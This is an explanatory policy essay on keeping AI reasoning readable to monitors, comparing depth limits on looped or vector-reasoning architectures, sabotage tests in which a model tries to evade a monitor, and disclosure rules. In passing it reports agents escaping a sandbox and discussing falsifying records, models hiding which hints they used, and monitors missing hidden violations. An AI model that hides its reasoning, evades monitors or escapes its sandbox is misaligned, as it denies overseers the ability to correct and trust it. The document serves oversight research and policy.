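A limit on depth would stop a company from building an agent that passes vectors to itself for a thousand steps. The company would have to go back to written reasoning, but the text might still become less and less useful to a monitor, for reasons unrelated to depth. OpenAI examined several of these reasons in its study of 10 November 2026. The results suggest that a limit could prevent an abrupt loss of readable reasoning, but that a gradual loss would continue.

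### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affected two properties that are easier to measure than monitorability itself. The first, no-CoT capability, is what a model can solve without writing down any reasoning. The second, chain-of-thought controllability, is a model's ability to change its written reasoning on request. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the models studied ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

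| Cause | What it can increase | Would a depth limit restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | No-CoT capability | No |
| Some changes in architecture | No-CoT capability | Yes, if they add enough depth |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability | No |
| Training on model-generated data | Controllability | No |

Ordinary training does not change a model's depth score as Sheffield and colleagues define it, even if a penalty on long reasoning makes that reasoning illegible.

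OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as companies scale them up. It also called both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. For example, a model might be able to avoid a particular word when asked without knowing which words would give it away. A large change in either proxy therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal loss of monitorability.

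### Control over written reasoning

The outlook was much better in March 2026, when OpenAI published an earlier study of controllability, meaning how well models can control their own reasoning when instructed to. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities had built CoT-Control, a benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks in which a model had to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a keyword, inserting a phrase or changing its writing style. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the 13 models tested included several from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight models. Their scores ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%, with DeepSeek R1 the lowest. OpenAI judged controllability unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

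Six months later, Astra scored 60.9%, almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's score, Financial Express reported. The March scores are not directly comparable, because controllability falls as models reason for longer, but a regulator who had relied on them would have had to reconsider by September.

In March, OpenAI found that additional post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, made reasoning less controllable, but in November it found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more controllable. These findings could both be right, since developers use reinforcement learning for many purposes and the studies covered different models. The Decoder pointed out in March that targeted training, which the first study had not explored, might raise controllability scores. Both studies suggest that larger models have more control over their reasoning.

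Direct training pressure on the written reasoning is another possible cause. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure would reduce it. Small accidents therefore seem unlikely to explain a change as large as Astra's.

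### What models can solve without writing

There is less evidence on what models can do without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute, which also made the 30-minute estimate for Astra, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-deployment tests.

Progress in pretraining gives a rough idea of how fast this ability might grow. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models, which measures how well they predict the next token in text they have not seen (lower is better). On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct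 next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse.

Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this. If the curve is accurate, capability without chain of thought (CoT) probably rose quickly in 2026 even without new architectures, and a depth limit would not have slowed that part of the rise.

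Models would also continue to get deeper within any limit that left them room to grow. The experiments on open models mentioned earlier found that 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could complete without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues' estimate of normal growth has depth rising by a factor of about 1.22 a year. Combining the two gives:

1.22^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 1.7

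On this calculation, greater depth alone would multiply the task length by about 1.7 each year. A limit set at twice today's depth would still allow the task length to grow sixfold, for example from 30 minutes to about three hours. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds for frontier models, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a limit loose enough for normal scaling would allow a lot more hidden reasoning.

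### How much architecture explains

The Stack reports that in September OpenAI denied that architecture had caused Astra's lower monitorability, and linked the drop to the model's ability to perform tasks without putting its reasoning into words. According to the November study, some architectural changes improve this ability. OpenAI's denial could still be correct if Astra's design did not include those changes, or if their effect was small.

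Mowshowitz expected a task length of five to nine minutes for Astra, so the institute's 30-minute estimate was 3.3 to six times as high. If the relationship from the open models holds, Astra would need about 1.6 to 2 times as many effective layers to account for the whole difference. This is consistent with Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping could therefore explain the whole difference, but so could better pretraining or test problems that had leaked into the training data.

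Looping is less likely to explain the jump in controllability, which OpenAI's November study linked to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Architecture may therefore explain much of what Astra can do without writing, but probably little of its control over what it writes. Separating the effects more precisely would be guesswork, since Astra appears to have combined better pretraining with a new design.

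A developer could test this by training two models on the same data, one looped and one ordinary, until they predicted text equally well. It would then compare which problems each could solve without writing out its reasoning, and how often a monitor caught each misbehaving. The test might understate the effect of looping, because a better architecture can itself improve prediction, which the test holds equal. No frontier developer appears to have published such a comparison.

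### Training models to write more useful reasoning

Training may recover some of the lost information. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They use mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a monitor thinks a model is equally likely to obey or refuse a dangerous request, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought raises the monitor's estimate of the probability of obeying to 90%, 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied 0.53 bits.

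The method needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar's team tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

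This method is promising because it addresses damage from training, which a depth limit would not. But a chain of thought can predict an answer well and still leave out why the model chose it. The team also wanted to avoid making models better at manipulating their reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee this. The method also needs written reasoning, so it would have much less to improve if a model reasoned mostly in vectors. It therefore works better as an addition to a depth limit than as a replacement.

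### What developers would give up

A depth limit would barely restrict the makers of looped models at first. It would treat a 60-layer block that runs twice the same as 120 separate layers, so a developer could choose whichever was cheaper. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, a model twice as deep would score about 22,000 with the dimensions used in the earlier example. That is well below a limit of 34,000, so Astra would probably still be legal.

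It is harder to estimate what a developer would lose by being unable to build much deeper models, because the result of any comparison depends on what the researcher keeps equal. Repeating layers adds arithmetic but no new weights, so a looped model could look much better than an ordinary model of the same size but no better than one that uses the same compute.

Astra's performance is only weak evidence of how much looping helps. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) places Astra at the frontier on an independent index of coding agents, but not far ahead of its rivals. A decisive advantage from looping might have produced a bigger lead, but Astra and its rivals also differ in size, data and training. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of looping, so we can't infer from Astra's modest lead how much an unrestricted version would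 gain.

Models that reason in vectors could do more of their reasoning out of a monitor's sight. An early example is Coconut, a 2024 method in which a model passes its internal activations to the next step instead of a token. Sheffield and colleagues are more concerned about scaled-up versions of a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes tokens as usual but also carries vectors forward, potentially across its whole context. With a context of about a million tokens, the hidden path could be about a million times as long as a single pass. A monitor would still see a chain of thought, but much of the reasoning could be missing from it.

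A vector step takes nearly as much computing as a written token, because each requires a pass through the same layers. Any large saving has to come from needing fewer steps, which may be possible because a vector can hold far more information than a token. A developer that stayed with text would lose almost nothing if one vector step could replace only one token, but if it could replace three, the developer would need about three times as much computing for the reasoning, and its customers would wait about three times as long. The number of tokens a vector step could replace in a frontier model does not appear to be public.

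Vectors also make training harder. When a developer trains an ordinary model on existing text, the computer can process all the tokens in parallel because they are already in the text. Each vector step needs the result of the previous one, so the steps have to run in order. This would offset some of the savings unless the developer found a way around it.

Developers already face a similar trade-off with text. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research showed that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more compute. For example, a model half the size of another can write twice as many tokens with roughly the same compute. If it needs three times as many, each answer takes about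 50% more compute.

A company that handles millions of requests has a strong reason to choose the model that writes less. A depth limit would still allow that choice, so monitors could end up with shorter and less informative text even if the company fully complied.

### Buying time or causing a distraction

A limit could still be worthwhile as a temporary measure. Ordinary models get about a fifth deeper each year, whereas a switch to vectors could increase depth a thousandfold in one generation. Without that jump, models would still need to write out their reasoning on hard enough tasks, which is an important advantage for monitors. OpenAI suggests that Astra's ability to evade its monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". The benefit would shrink as models learned to solve harder problems without writing. If pretraining continues to improve at its 2026 pace, that could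 happen well before ordinary models reach the limit.

Readable text also provides evidence that is hard to get from actions. In a November study, OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports rates of 57% to 83.7% in one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in episodes of real use. Someone who saw only the models' actions would have had much less reason to doubt that the evaluation reflected normal behaviour. The figures are probably underestimates, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

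One objection to limiting architecture is that the effort would be better spent on interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal signals mean, and on monitoring what agents do. Evidence for this comes from a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models, so it could not use another company's model for this.

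Older experiments also show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models' reasoning was readable, and a limit on depth would not have made them mention the hints more often.

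The monitoring result is alarming, but it is a single comparison in a simulation. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or the reason the monitor got worse, and Guan and colleagues found that reading the chain of thought works better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings. A sensible response would be to have one monitor judge the actions and another judge the reasoning, so that a persuasive explanation can't cancel a warning based on what the agent did. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of protection alongside other methods.

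Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI already uses other models to review an agent's reasoning and tool use, alongside the probes on internal activity. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. These are good results by OpenAI's own account, but because the system also reads written reasoning, they do not establish that probes and action monitoring would be enough on their own.

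Interpretability may eventually fill that gap. Mowshowitz reports that researchers from Goodfire will work inside OpenAI, analysing models' internal signals to monitor and debug training runs. A depth limit would divert few resources from this work, because calculating a model's depth takes few researchers and almost no computing. The more serious risk is that a limit could distract legislators, who might pass it, see every company comply, and assume that monitors can still understand what the models are doing.

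One way to reduce that risk is to limit pretraining, as Pachocki proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Perplexity would capture progress in pretraining that a depth limit misses, though he acknowledges that it does not capture advances made after pretraining. A depth limit could carry the same condition, so that a company would have to show it could monitor deeper models before building them.

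## Three forms a restriction could take

A rule could limit a model's depth but lift the limit for companies that show they can monitor deeper models. This would combine two kinds of rule, one about how a company builds a model and one about how the model performs in tests. Researchers proposed each kind separately in 2026, along with a third that would let developers build what they like if they publish enough about it. The three differ mainly in when somebody has to decide and who loses out if the evidence is unclear.

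To compare the three forms, suppose a company's current model has 120 layers and an opaque serial depth of 11,160, as in the earlier calculation. Its researchers build a prototype that runs a 60-layer block eight times before each token, giving it a depth of 8 × 60 × 93 = 44,640, four times that of the current model. The prototype took about as much computing to train and gets better benchmark scores, so the company plans to train a full-scale version with ten times as much computing. In tests, each model did something forbidden in 200 runs. A monitor caught the current model in 180 of its runs (90%) and the prototype in 172 (86%).

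### Prohibiting the design

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief contains a mild architecture rule. It recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until interpretability offers similar insight. It also asks them to develop and publish standard tests of monitorability, and to take the scores into account when choosing algorithms, data and architecture. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

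The prototype is close to the opposite case, with a clear gain in ability and a small loss of monitoring. The brief also allows other considerations to override its recommendations. The company could therefore build the full-scale model and still reasonably claim to follow the brief's recommendations.

A binding rule would need a numerical limit, which could be set using the measure developed by Sheffield and colleagues. A limit of 34,000 would prohibit the prototype, while a limit of 100,000 would allow it. The company would know whether the prototype was allowed before training anything, because the regulator would already have made the difficult decision when it chose the limit.

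The company would give up whatever the better scores were worth. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls for technical research on how large the efficiency gains from reasoning in vectors are likely to be, since this would determine how much companies would lose by staying with text and how likely they would be to agree to it. Without that research, a legislature would not know how much companies would lose under a limit. The paper leaves open whether policies to protect readable reasoning might backfire.

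The clause itself could be short:

> A developer may not train or run a large general-purpose model whose opaque serial depth exceeds the limit. The developer must file its calculation of that depth before training begins.

The definitions would take up much more space:

- **Large:** the rule needs a size below which researchers can experiment freely. If the prototype falls below it, the company may build the prototype but not the full-scale version.
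- **General-purpose:** Redwood Research's reporting proposal leaves out specialised image generators, and the same exemption would make sense here.
- **Depth:** the law must fix the method of calculation, what counts as a readable step and which number of loops to use.
- **The limit:** somebody needs the power to revise it, because ordinary models get deeper every year.

This approach is attractive mainly because it is precise. One participant in an online discussion of how to restrict hidden reasoning guessed that designs with unbounded serial depth had about a 25% chance of becoming a problem. The same person was sure that training would make written reasoning harder to understand, but thought that unbounded designs could quickly become much more dangerous and that a law could define them exactly. This argument applies only weakly to the prototype, because it still writes a token after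 every eight loops.

The rule could also forbid a design that turns out to be safe. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* who had worked with Huginn, a looped research model, suggested that models that can stop after a variable number of loops may be easier to interpret than ordinary models of equal depth, because their internal state after each loop has to correspond to something they could output. The commenter thought they would still be harder to interpret than ordinary models with the same number of weights. A depth limit would treat the prototype like an ordinary model with 480 layers, which may be too harsh. But the commenter considered loops much worse for monitoring than a chain of thought, because they reveal one token at a time instead of connected reasoning.

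Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) reports that the company has applied its work on opaque serial depth to DiffusionGemma, hoping to establish a standard way to assess unusual designs. A regulator could use such an assessment to grant exceptions.

### Testing whether a model can get past its monitor

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, has proposed a rule based on results. AI companies would agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete serious sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to help it succeed. The monitor could use whatever interpretability tools the company uses in practice.

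Hubinger argues that companies' risk reports depend above all on the claim that models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught. That claim depends on models having to write down the details. He objects to hidden reasoning and training on chains of thought almost entirely because they could make the claim false. Supporters of these methods mostly reply that overseers will still be able to monitor the models, because either interpretability will improve or the right training will make models explain themselves more fully. He argues that if they are right, tests should show it, so both sides should be able to accept his rule.

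In these tests, the model does an ordinary job and a secret harmful one at the same time while a monitor of similar ability watches. The tests measure what the model can do, so the testers don't wait for it to misbehave by choice. A company whose model got past the monitor could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model hard to monitor.

This rule would also respond to changes that a depth limit misses, such as better pretraining. One of Hubinger's supporters pointed out that the rule would therefore partly cap general ability, since ordinary scaling also improves reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The supporter considered this an advantage, because interpretability and monitoring would have to keep up with the models.

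Hubinger says the trickiest part is deciding how hard testers should try to get the model past the monitor. They could start by training the model directly to complete the tasks without alerting the monitor, and he believes today's models would still fail even after this training. He expects this test to become too severe over time, because it would teach a model to evade the monitor far more thoroughly than its normal training would. Testers should then apply only about as much pressure as the model would realistically experience. The company knows its training best, so it would be well placed to argue for a gentle test.

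The choice of monitor also matters. Under a rule requiring monitors to catch 80% of violations, GPT-6 Astra would have passed the UK AI Security Institute's simulation when the monitor saw only its actions (81% caught), but failed when the monitor also saw its full reasoning (49%). Exame reports that the institute considered its evaluations less effective and less comparable because OpenAI restricted which models could process that reasoning. A law would have to give outside testers the right to choose their own monitor.

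It would also have to limit false alarms, because a monitor could catch every bad case by flagging everything. OpenAI has published most of the datasets it uses to test monitorability, along with code for its scoring method (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The score multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, so a monitor that flagged every case would score 1 × 0 = 0. If the monitor leaves 95% of harmless cases alone, the company's current model scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the prototype scores 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.817.

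The difference between 0.855 and 0.817 may be due to chance. With 200 runs for each model, a drop from 90% to 86% has a margin of error of about six points, so the monitor could be anywhere from two points better to ten points worse at catching the prototype. The company's product team could therefore dismiss the result as noise while its safety team treats it as a warning. To detect a real drop of four points reliably, the testers would need about 1,000 runs for each model.

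A clause based on Hubinger's proposal could look like this:

> A developer may not use a frontier model internally until tests show that the model cannot complete serious sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing. The developer must run an equally capable monitor whenever it uses the model.

The law would have to define serious sabotage and specify how hard the testers must try, how many violations the monitor may miss and how many false alarms it may raise. It would also have to define when internal use begins. Otherwise, a company could call months of work with the prototype "research" and postpone the test until the full-scale model was ready.

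The July attack is the reason for the clause's second sentence. Someone objected to Hubinger that companies had just failed to catch their own models in several serious incidents, so their claims about monitoring were hard to believe. Good test results give little assurance if the company then leaves the monitor off, as OpenAI did in the July evaluations.

### Deciding before or after training

The person who replied to Hubinger in the most detail would tentatively prefer his rule to no commitment, but thought a rule on architecture would work better while companies are competing.

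The critic first objects that his test takes place too late. By then, many people at the company have worked hard on the model and have strong reasons to release it. They would argue about whether the testers tried too hard, whether the test resembled real use and, if the company claimed that its interpretability tools had improved enough, whether that was true. The same argument would happen with every new model, and the critic expects the decision to favour deployment every time.

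Hubinger's remedy of undoing the harmful change is also expensive, because if the design is at fault, the company has to train the model again. For the full-scale version of the prototype, this would mean discarding ten times the computing that went into the current model. The critic expects companies to try a cheaper compromise, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, and then to dispute whether it worked.

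OpenAI's conduct somewhat supports this prediction. The company reported a substantial decrease in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this to suggest that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. But OpenAI had not promised to hold back a model with such results, so the episode doesn't show how a company would behave under Hubinger's rule.

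The second objection is that tests cover only a few known kinds of misbehaviour. A chain of thought can reveal things that nobody thought to test for. In the Hugging Face investigation, it showed agents discussing how to falsify records. If a new design preserved a monitor's scores on sabotage tasks but removed this other information, the test would overestimate how safe the model was. The critic adds that hidden reasoning might make a model more likely to scheme, which a test of ability would not measure.

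Hubinger replied that it is much easier to get a new design removed from the next training run, once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring, than to stop people from trying something that might be harmless. OpenAI's response to the July attack partly supports him, since it shut down the research model responsible for most of the attack, but the evidence in that case was a break-in at another company.

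The critic agreed that evidence helps but doubted that it would arrive in time, because a new architecture might make little difference at first but cause hidden reasoning to grow faster. Suppose the longest task that ordinary models can complete without writing anything takes 30 minutes, and that this limit doubles with each generation. With the new architecture, the limit starts at 33 minutes, a difference that a test could easily miss, but triples with each generation.

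| | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 30 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Second generation | 1 hour | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| Third generation | 2 hours | 4 hours 57 minutes |
| Fourth generation | 4 hours | 14 hours 51 minutes |

By the time the difference is obvious, the company may have built its hardware, software and research plans around the new design. The critic concluded that the best time to argue about architecture is now, before companies have invested heavily in new designs and while political interest is high.

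These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that any real architecture behaves this way. The possibility alone doesn't justify a ban, because the same argument would apply to almost any new design. A developer could test the idea fairly cheaply by training small, medium and large versions of the prototype and comparing how fast their hidden reasoning grows.

The objection about cost also depends on when the company runs the tests. If it has to test the prototype, it has spent only a tenth of the price of the full-scale version and can still change its plans. Hubinger's rule would require that test only if the company uses the prototype internally. A law could remove that condition by requiring tests before the company starts a much larger training run.

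### Publishing the evidence

The third approach would leave the decision to the company. Redwood Research's plan of September 2026 has three parts, each of which would give outsiders some information about the prototype.

First, the company would regularly publish verified information about the depth of its most capable models. The plan covers any general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. The prototype would almost certainly qualify if the company's current model is among the best available. Redwood Research wants to include research prototypes so that public understanding can keep up with new designs, and because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its research.

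Under the plan, the company would ideally report the greatest depth among models with "non-trivial usage" and the depths of its most widely used models, but a prototype with a handful of users might affect neither figure. OpenAI's research model had only a few users, but OpenAI ran it in tens of thousands of agents. A law should therefore measure usage by the amount of computing as well as the number of people.

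Besides depth, companies could track how much a new method improves a model's score without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves the model's overall score on an index of many benchmarks. Suppose earlier models gained half a point without written reasoning for every point they gained overall. If the prototype gains four points overall but six without written reasoning, the new design has probably moved a lot of ability into hidden reasoning. This comparison might reveal the pattern the critic fears before sabotage tests do.

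In the second part of the plan, outside experts would review the company's evidence on monitorability about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased depth. They would see unredacted results, check whether the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. Redwood Research suggests testing a model at several levels of effort, from a simple instruction to evade the monitor to heavy training. The company would publish the range of results, so nobody would have to agree in advance on which level is fair.

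The reviewers could also check, in cases of real misbehaviour, how much of the planning the model wrote down and whether a weaker monitor would have noticed. In a more ambitious test, researchers would train a fault into a model and see whether auditors who read its reasoning could explain the fault. Hubinger's critic made a similar point in favour of disclosure. These tests may be too experimental to decide whether a company can use a model, but the results would still be informative.

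Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would convince it that a design was acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly what share of its research computing and researchers it devotes to risky designs, so that outsiders could anticipate a prototype before it was built.

Davies and Bearman focus on what developers should report about each model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Davies and Oliver Guest proposed access for outside researchers and four indicators that track the conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring listed earlier: naturalness (how readable the text is), faithfulness (how well it reflects the computation), detection (how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor) and uplift (how much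 the text adds to watching actions). For naturalness, the November version suggests a scale from 0 to 4, with an AI grader checked against human ratings. Faithfulness needs several tests because text can mislead in different ways.

The November version extends the access requirement to details of the architecture and counts the two together as a fifth indicator. A looped model still produces a chain of thought, so access to that text alone could give outsiders false confidence.

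These indicators came from a list of 21, which the paper scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative each would be and how easily outsiders could verify it. Direct training pressure on the chain of thought got the top score for informativeness and the lowest for verifiability, so the paper did not select it. That is understandable, but it leaves out what the paper calls the best-documented cause of disguised reasoning. A law could close this gap by letting inspectors see training records.

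Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. They gave all three companies full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. They conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported every indicator, although no company has reported the other four fully. The companies use different tasks and definitions, so even their uplift scores are hard to compare.

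Two tests of the same property can also disagree. Hint experiments like Anthropic's check whether a model's explanation mentions the hint it used. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava in which, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this check counted as faithful on other measures. A company that could choose its own test could pick the one with the more flattering result. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests because companies would learn to optimise for them, but this makes it harder to compare companies.

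Publication could also reveal to every competitor that a method works, for example by showing that a model with four times the usual depth gets better scores. Anthropic has warned that sharing architectural details with evaluators carries a high risk of leaks, though it would generally try to share those that are highly relevant to a risk assessment. But reports could also reassure companies that their rivals are not secretly using such designs, which would make it easier for each company to avoid using them.

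A disclosure clause would be the easiest of the three to pass:

> Every six months, a developer must publish a report giving the depth of its near-frontier models, its evidence on how well people can monitor them, and its policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning. An independent reviewer with access to the full evidence must state whether the report is accurate.

The definition of "near-frontier" would determine whether the prototype appears in the report. The law would also have to define who counts as independent and what the company may redact. The law should not require companies to publish raw reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum decided against recommending publication because it could pressure developers to tidy up the text. Both disclosure proposals would give only selected outsiders access to the raw reasoning. EU rules already require some of this information, but only when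 a company releases a model.

### Combining the forms

| | Design limit | Outcome test | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The regulator, by setting the limit | Whoever judges the test | The company |
| When? | Before training | Before internal use | At any time; outsiders learn within about six months |
| What happens to the prototype? | Illegal at 34,000, legal at 100,000 | Unclear from 200 runs | The company reports it and can continue |
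| What does a refusal cost? | The value of the better scores | The work on a trained model | Nothing, because nobody can refuse |
| What could it miss? | Harder-to-read text and better pretraining | Behaviour nobody thought to test | A company that reports a problem and carries on |

Hubinger's critic wanted companies to commit to both an architecture rule and a monitorability rule. The architecture rule would reduce the number of hard-to-monitor models that reach the monitorability tests, and so reduce expensive arguments about finished models. It would also give interpretability researchers more time. The tests would still catch models that had become hard to monitor for reasons unrelated to depth.

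Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggested another way to combine a design rule with testing in a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, developers would preserve transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation, and anyone who departed from written reasoning would have to demonstrate that monitorability had not suffered. The design rule would be the default, and developers could obtain an exception with good test results. This answers much of the objection that a ban might forbid a safe design, because the developer could prove that the design was safe.

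The burden of proof also determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Two hundred runs would not be enough to show whether the prototype was harder to monitor, so the company could go ahead if the regulator had the burden of proof, but would have to wait if the burden were its own. Placing the burden on the company seems fairer, because it has the model and can run more tests for far less than the full-scale version would cost.

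A combined law could let a company build prototypes above the depth limit if it reported them to outside reviewers. Before a much larger training run, the company would have to show that monitors worked about as well on the prototype as on its current model. It would repeat the test on the full-scale model before using it internally, since larger models may behave differently.

The law would also have to define "about as well". No set of tests can prove there was no loss at all, so requiring zero loss would amount to a ban. Suppose the law permits a loss of up to two percentage points, and the company repeats the tests with 1,000 runs for each model. If the catch rates are still 90% and 86%, the true loss is probably between one and seven points. The company has not shown that the loss is within the two-point limit, so it doesn't get its exception.

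The company would still have an easy alternative, which is to run the block six times instead of eight in the full-scale version. The depth would then be 6 × 60 × 93 = 33,480, just under the limit of 34,000. The company could train this version without an exception and would probably keep some of the improvement, but someone would have to check that the company didn't raise the number back to eight.

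## The case for and against a restriction, and who could enforce it

Checking whether a company runs a block of layers six times or eight is worthwhile only if a limit on repetitions is justified and somebody can enforce it. Many people at the leading laboratories want some kind of shared rule. But the US government distrusts their motives, antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on a rule among themselves, and some of their colleagues think readable reasoning is the wrong thing to protect.

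### The public's interest in readable reasoning

If an agent plans an attack in reasoning that nobody can read, the victims will mostly be people who had no say in the agent's design. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) argues that a few decision-makers may be putting everyone else at risk to protect their companies' value. Galetti also suspects a financial motive for hidden reasoning, because a company that doesn't know what its models intend has nothing to disclose to investors. He admits he is speculating, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI designed Astra for this reason. The incentive could still matter under the state laws. They forbid knowingly false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that can't read its models' reasoning can truthfully say it has seen nothing alarming in it.

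Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's claim that Astra takes few serial steps. The online post *What is neuralese?* points out that they have no direct evidence for it. After an incident, they may need the written reasoning to find out what happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn (2026) this about the July attack in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*. He called OpenAI's use of looping "potentially reckless".

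This argument supports public inspection as much as it supports a limit. Airline passengers can't inspect an engine either, and they fly because a regulator can. But an inspector who learns that a model reasons in vectors still can't tell what it is planning. Inspection could replace a limit only if someone could decode the vectors or otherwise show that the model was safe.

### A race that companies say they don't want

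Suppose two companies each earn 10 units of value while both keep their models' reasoning readable. If only one switches to reasoning in vectors, it earns 14 and the other earns 6. If both switch, neither has an advantage, and each earns 8 because their models are harder to control. Each company earns more by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and each earns 8 instead of 10.

A penalty of 5 for every violation would change this. A company that violated the restriction alone would earn 9, compared with 10 if it complied, and a company that followed its rival in violating it would earn 3, compared with 6 if it complied. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 8 to deter them.

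The numbers are invented, but people at the companies describe their situation in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the same reasoning to the speed of AI development. On architecture, Tomek Korbak wrote while at OpenAI that the day a frontier laboratory trained an unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI. He wanted the laboratories to commit jointly to preventing it. Pachocki warns that a false belief could be enough to start a race into unmonitorability. If rivals wrongly think that OpenAI has given up readable reasoning, they may do the same to keep pace.

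A rule might be unnecessary if losing readability mainly hurt the company that lost it. In the example, a company that earned only 9 by moving alone would have no reason to go first. Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees, since few customers would want an unreliable model that nobody could monitor. But he still expects companies to sacrifice too much readability, because readability protects everyone and each company counts only its own share of the benefit. He also doubts that companies will keep depth low if greater depth works better.

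For these reasons Mowshowitz wants rules, and laws if necessary. He complains that researchers currently settle such questions by arguing on social media. He considers government action the best solution, but since governments aren't ready, he wants companies to make explicit commitments in the meantime. He would normally weigh each technique's benefits against the loss of monitoring that comes with less readable reasoning. He would accept an absolute legal ban on a technique if companies would otherwise find it too tempting, though he concedes that such a ban would have the problems of a full pause on a smaller scale.

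### Acting early and leaving other research alone

Hubinger's critic wanted to settle the question before companies had invested heavily in new designs. Alex Mallen, also a safety researcher, gives another reason to act early. Models that can reason privately with no limit on length may learn concepts that people don't have, and groups of agents may start exchanging vectors because it is more efficient. Switching back to models that reason in ordinary language would then be very expensive.

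Political resistance would also grow. Axios reports that investors' hopes for AI already support roughly 40% of the US stock market. A rule against a design that few companies sell would threaten much less of that value than a rule against AI companies' main products.

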